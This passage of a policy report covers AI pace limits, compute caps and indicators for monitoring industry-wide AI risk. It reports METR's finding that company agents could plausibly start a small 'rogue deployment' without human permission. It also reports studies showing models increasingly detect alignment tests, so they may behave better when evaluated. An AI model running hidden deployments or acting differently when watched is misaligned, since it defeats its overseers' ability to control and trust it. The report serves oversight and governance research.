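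Limiting the growth of capabilities directly would require a common scale and tests that companies can't easily manipulate. Lifland and colleagues suggest something like Epoch AI's index, with some private tests added. Evaluators would also need access to unreleased models, which a company can use to speed up its own research. Companies now want high scores to impress customers, but a company near its limit would benefit from a low score, so evaluators would have to check that it had tried to get the model's best performance.

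Limits on computing power avoid some of this difficulty, and California may try one before Congress does. On 7 December 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A company could still speed up under a cap on shares by buying more computers, since 10% of a doubled computing supply equals 20% of the original.

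### What American limits cannot reach

A limit on pace would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, such as those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would still delay the next dangerous capability and give defenders more time to fix software before an open model gained that capability.

Foreign developers are the larger problem. American regulators can restrict what a Chinese company sells in the United States, but they can't inspect its computers in China. Opponents of a pace limit fear that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced research to steal.

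How much time this would gain depends on how heavily Chinese companies rely on American progress. If they are four months behind and the United States halves its pace, they catch up in eight months at their present speed, or in 16 months if they slow down by a quarter. Moonshot attributes much of its recent progress in hacking to its own training, which suggests that copying explains only part of that progress. An American limit could therefore gain valuable time, but any gain beyond a year or two would depend on China's agreement or on a much larger slowdown there.

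A domestic limit could still be useful. The United States could offer to keep its limit only if China adopted a similar one, which would be more credible than asking China to slow down first. Lifland and colleagues want an international agreement to replace the domestic rules as early as possible.

### Costs, incumbents and uncertain thresholds

A slower pace would also delay benefits, including medical ones, and the deaths of people waiting for a treatment matter as much as deaths in a disaster. The case for a limit therefore depends on how much the extra time would reduce risk, which Gan's illustrative figures can't settle.

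Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. FRONTIER's sponsors tried to avoid this by tying the heaviest duties to AI spending. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. A limit on growth is harder to make neutral. If every company may gain 10 points a year, the leader stays ahead while the rule lasts. Allowing followers to grow faster would be fairer to them but bring more companies to the dangerous level sooner.

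Legislators also have little evidence for any particular threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation praises FRONTIER for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice keep changing. That makes the rules easier to update, but two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same model. SAFE relies more on the government's own standards, and most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. In Gan's example, companies that race complete the takeoff in that time.

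FRONTIER's July text would let the regulator raise the computing threshold as training methods improve, but not lower it. Raising it would spare harmless start-ups as computing becomes cheaper. However, better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so the regulator might need to lower the threshold to keep covering the same danger.

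## Monitoring the whole industry: what is measured now and what is missing

A government that wanted to limit the pace of AI, or to know whether total risk was rising, would need measurements that cover more than one company. Several organisations now publish such measurements, but they have much better evidence on what the best models can do than on how many people could misuse those abilities or how well society would cope.

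### How fast models are improving

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI lists a record of 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Its newsletter of 11 November reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On these figures, the record rose by about 15 points a year until March 2026 and about 23 points a year after that.

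A record depends on one model, so it doesn't change when a second or a fifth company reaches the same level. It can also make one company's progress look like the whole industry's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong points out that the record began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI sped up when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores show a similar doubling in the rate of improvement only in late 2025. AI may have begun to accelerate Anthropic's research, or Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. The difference matters because research that speeds itself up could keep accelerating, while a new method might give each company only one boost.

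The units are uncertain too. A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, so ten points near the top may not be the same improvement as ten points lower down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, rose steadily.

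In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives the correct next word fragment a probability of 50% has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, on that fragment. At 75%, the loss is 0.29. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

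All 13 models come from one company, and the change may have a mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the sudden improvement may be the result of two years of delayed work being released at once.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Comparing companies is even harder, because loss figures depend on how each company splits text into fragments and what data it uses.

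A shared measure could still help companies slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern, companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

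The abilities most relevant to runaway progress are hard to track by any method. METR tests public models on skills used in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### Following many developers at once

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, compares developers on danger as well as ability. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report from its monitoring platform, on the third quarter of 2025. The report covered models from 15 developers and gave each model a Risk Index in four areas. Over the previous year, the highest index so far rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

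The industry's worst case got worse while the GPT and Claude families, from two leading developers, kept a low index throughout. This is the pattern that critics of company grades describe, although a scorecard covering all 15 developers could have shown which models were responsible. A 50% rise in the index doesn't mean that a catastrophe became 50% more likely. The industry figure is a running maximum, so it can never fall, even if every new model is safer. That is reasonable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but too pessimistic for a closed model that its developer has withdrawn.

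Concordia AI also studies single models in depth, as in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for but could not revise or veto. Such assessments would make a scorecard more accurate, but adding up the risk across the industry would require comparable assessments from other developers.

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier AI systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 of them. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, models succeeded about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. These results predate Mythos Preview. They measure what models can do in tests, not how many people could use them to do harm.

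METR has had the deepest access to companies' unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

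This pilot came close to measuring a risk across companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR let them remove private information. Any of them could also have left silently before agreeing to disclose anything, which could make the industry look safer than it is. If the most dangerous of five companies left, readers would see an accurate report on the other four. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly to protect its working relationships with them. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

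Outside this group, even basic facts are missing. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that model, and nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

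Nobody has a good count of who uses these models either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Better tracking would help measure use by ordinary businesses, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that hostile users can get around most methods of monitoring how AI spreads.

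### Comparing how models behave

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI found that some models have much stronger safeguards than others. Two sets of comparisons in December looked at behaviour across the market. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five tests. A model scores well if it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, though refusals count for more. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

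Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. This matches what a determined attacker could do, though it may look unfair to open developers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another project, which compared leading models as autonomous agents and found that open-weight models fared worst. A year earlier, Concordia AI had found open and closed models about equally safe overall, except on biological risks. The projects used different tests, so this doesn't prove that open models have become relatively less safe.

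Averages can also hide a model's worst behaviour. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) combines 19 public benchmarks on the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Switching from average to worst-case scoring lowered the scores of 18 models by 14 to 37 points.

Models may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment by Girit, Hariharan and Shor with 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. An index of behaviour could therefore improve from year to year because models got better at spotting tests.

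### Counting incidents

Records of real events avoid that problem. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports and include everything from fake videos to car crashes. They show the range of harms well, but their totals are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Near-misses, in which something dangerous happened without causing a disaster, would be a better guide. METR's president discussed such patterns across the industry at a Senate hearing on AI agents that September (Painter, 2026, introduction to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

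A count of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI. Suppose agents work for 10 million hours in a year and have 20 near-misses, of which a quarter become public, adding five reports to the database. The next year, agents work for 30 million hours and have 60 near-misses, of which half become public, adding 30 reports. Reports have risen sixfold and near-misses have tripled, but the rate of near-misses per hour hasn't changed. The tripling matters for total risk, but neither the number of reports nor the hourly rate shows it. Companies know how many hours their own agents work, so a regulator could fill part of this gap by requiring them to report those hours.

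### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about risks that no test or incident count captures well. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

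Five risks kept more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with those efforts:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- centralisation of power (11%)

Saeri and colleagues found that many experts attributed the persistence of these risks to structural causes, such as economies of scale in computing. They argue that technical safeguards in a developer's models can't resolve these causes, which need competition policy, labour protection and other kinds of governance. This is their interpretation, since the survey didn't ask how well particular measures would work. It is convincing for inequality and the centralisation of power, because a perfectly obedient model could still make its owner richer and more powerful. It is less convincing for weapons and cyberattacks,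 where Saeri and colleagues themselves expect model safeguards to help. The estimate for competitive dynamics, perhaps the most structural risk, fell by more than half, so the experts apparently thought structural risks could be reduced.

A survey of this kind can show which risks worry experts most, where they disagree and whom they hold responsible. Repeating it with the same people could also show whether their concern was growing. It can't establish how often catastrophes will happen. The figures are averages, which a few very worried people can raise sharply. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 92%, the average is 11%. For some risks, only 34 experts answered.

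Experts on a risk may also overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but their threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, compared with one million deaths or $100 billion in losses in the Delphi study. The Delphi experts answered before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 existed, so their estimates need updating.

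### Seven candidate indicators

Governments don't need a reliable probability of catastrophe to notice that conditions are getting worse. The following measures could be a starting point:

| Indicator | What would move it | Who could collect it | How someone could game it | Prediction or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest widely available safeguard | Release of a capable model that is easier to misuse | Government and independent testers | Training a model to refuse known test questions | Partly predicts misuse, because attackers can choose their model |
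| Capability lag | Open releases, copying, theft or a leap at the frontier | Epoch AI and government testers | Tuning open models for public tests, or keeping closed models secret | Describes how long defenders have |
| Developers near the frontier | New companies, cheaper training or mergers | Testers with access to unreleased models | Hiding a model's full ability | Describes competition and the number of possible sources of harm |
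| Pace of progress | Better methods, more computing or automated research | Epoch AI and the developers | Shifting gains to abilities that the tests miss | Describes how quickly conditions change |
| Share of protections that depend on rivals | New competitor clauses, or laws that override them | Anyone who reads the safety frameworks | Deleting the clause but keeping the practice | Describes how protections could fail under pressure |
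| Near-misses, in total and per hour of use | More agents, riskier agents or weaker supervision | A regulator that takes confidential reports | Reporting fewer incidents, or counting trivial tasks as use | May predict accidents, but unproven for catastrophes |
| Society's readiness | Faster software updates, emergency drills or medical stocks | Emergency agencies, hospitals and utilities | Writing plans that nobody tests | Partly predicts how much harm an attack would do |

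To find the weakest safeguard, testers would list the widely available models that pass a dangerous capability threshold and identify the easiest to misuse. For an open-weight model, they could estimate how much it costs to train away its refusals. Publishing the model's name would help attackers choose it, so testers might publish only the result and share the rest with the developer and governments.

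The number of developers near the frontier should also be measured against a fixed level of ability. If three companies are always within ten points of the leader, a count based on distance from the leader stays at three even as all of them become more dangerous. Counting how many have passed a fixed level would show the change.

Competitor clauses in safety frameworks already give some evidence of how rivals depend on one another. Counting these clauses would be a crude measure, because a promise to delay a dangerous model matters far more than a promise about the timing of a report. Most companies also seem badly prepared to judge what is happening elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of twelve companies 10% or less for monitoring changes in outside risk.

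Readiness is the broadest indicator. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework covers a country's vulnerability and its ability to cope with harm and adapt, with examples such as public health, emergency services and policy. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to measure what a company contributes. Under such a measure, Anthropic could get credit for letting defenders use Mythos Preview early. But hospitals and utilities have to prepare too, so help from AI companies isn't enough to make a country ready.

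None of the seven indicators covers harmful interactions between agents well. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) suggests that financial regulators could track what share of all transactions agents make, how concentrated that share is, and whether agents tend to act alike. Regulators would also need a model of the financial system to identify what level of agent activity is dangerous. Measuring a gradual loss of human influence would require other data, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

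### Better grades and a worse world

An invented example shows how company grades could improve while all seven indicators worsen. Four developers make up the whole industry. Over a year, A hires independent auditors, B publishes its whistleblowing policy, and C runs its first trial of whether its model helps people cause harm. D, which publishes its weights, writes its first safety framework and removes hacking material from its training data. Reviewers reward all of them:

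| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of developer A | C+ | B |
| Grade of developer B | C | C+ |
| Grade of developer C | D+ | C- |
| Grade of developer D | D | C- |
| Harmful requests refused by the weakest model that is good at hacking | 85% | 10% |
| Capability lag | 8 months | 4 months |
| Developers with models that are good at hacking | 2 | 4 |
| Pace of progress, in index points a year | 14 | 20 |
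| Protections that depend on rivals | 20% | 40% |
| Near-misses per million hours of agent use | 2 | 3 |
| Time for half of hospitals to install an urgent update | 30 days | 35 days |

In the first year, only A and B have models that are good at hacking, and both models are closed. By the second year, general progress in coding has made C's and D's models good at hacking too, despite D's data removal. Anyone can now download D's model and train away most of its refusals. A and B have also added competitor clauses, which lost them some credit, but less than they gained elsewhere.

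Suppose 100 groups want to attack hospitals, each makes one request to the capable model that refuses least, and one in ten of those that get help succeeds. Fifteen groups get help in the first year and 90 in the second, so the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1.5 to nine. Better refusals by A's model wouldn't prevent this increase, because the attackers would still use D's.

A grader could sensibly have lowered D's grade by giving open release enough weight, but the lower grade still wouldn't show that the lag had halved or that hospitals had become slower. Only the first indicator directly enters the calculation of successful attacks. The lag and the pace would have been useful earlier, as a warning that an open model was about to reach the threshold.

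### One number or several

A single index of total risk would be easier to report than seven indicators, and politicians might pay more attention to it. A law could also require action, such as a slowdown, when the index passed a certain level.

However, when an index combines several measures into a single number, an improvement in one area can cancel out a dangerous change in another. Suppose an index averages three scores from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more danger. The score for weak safeguards rises from 20 to 80, while the score for pace falls from 60 to 40 and the score for poor readiness falls from 70 to 30. The index stays at 50, although attackers can now get help they couldn't get before. Different weights would produce a different result, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out the right ones. Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard deals with this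 partly by letting users change how it combines the evidence.

If an index had legal consequences, companies would also have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way available. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends that those who monitor networks of agents keep changing their measures and hide the exact triggers, as financial auditors do. Secrecy would make the index harder to game but would also keep the public from checking whether officials had ignored a warning. A government could publish the indicators and their trends while keeping the test questions private.

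When measures are reported separately, people can quote whichever one suits them. A company could point to better readiness and a campaigner to a shorter lag. Publishing all the measures on a fixed schedule, with a warning level for each set in advance, would make this harder. It may also help to compare indicators that share a unit, much as banking supervisors ask whether a firm has enough capital for its risks. In the earlier example of software flaws, repairs took about six and a half months, so a capability lag of four months would give attackers about two and a half months to exploit the remaining flaws. A government can act on that gap more easily than on a general score because it can see how to close it, either by delaying the open release or by speeding up the repairs.
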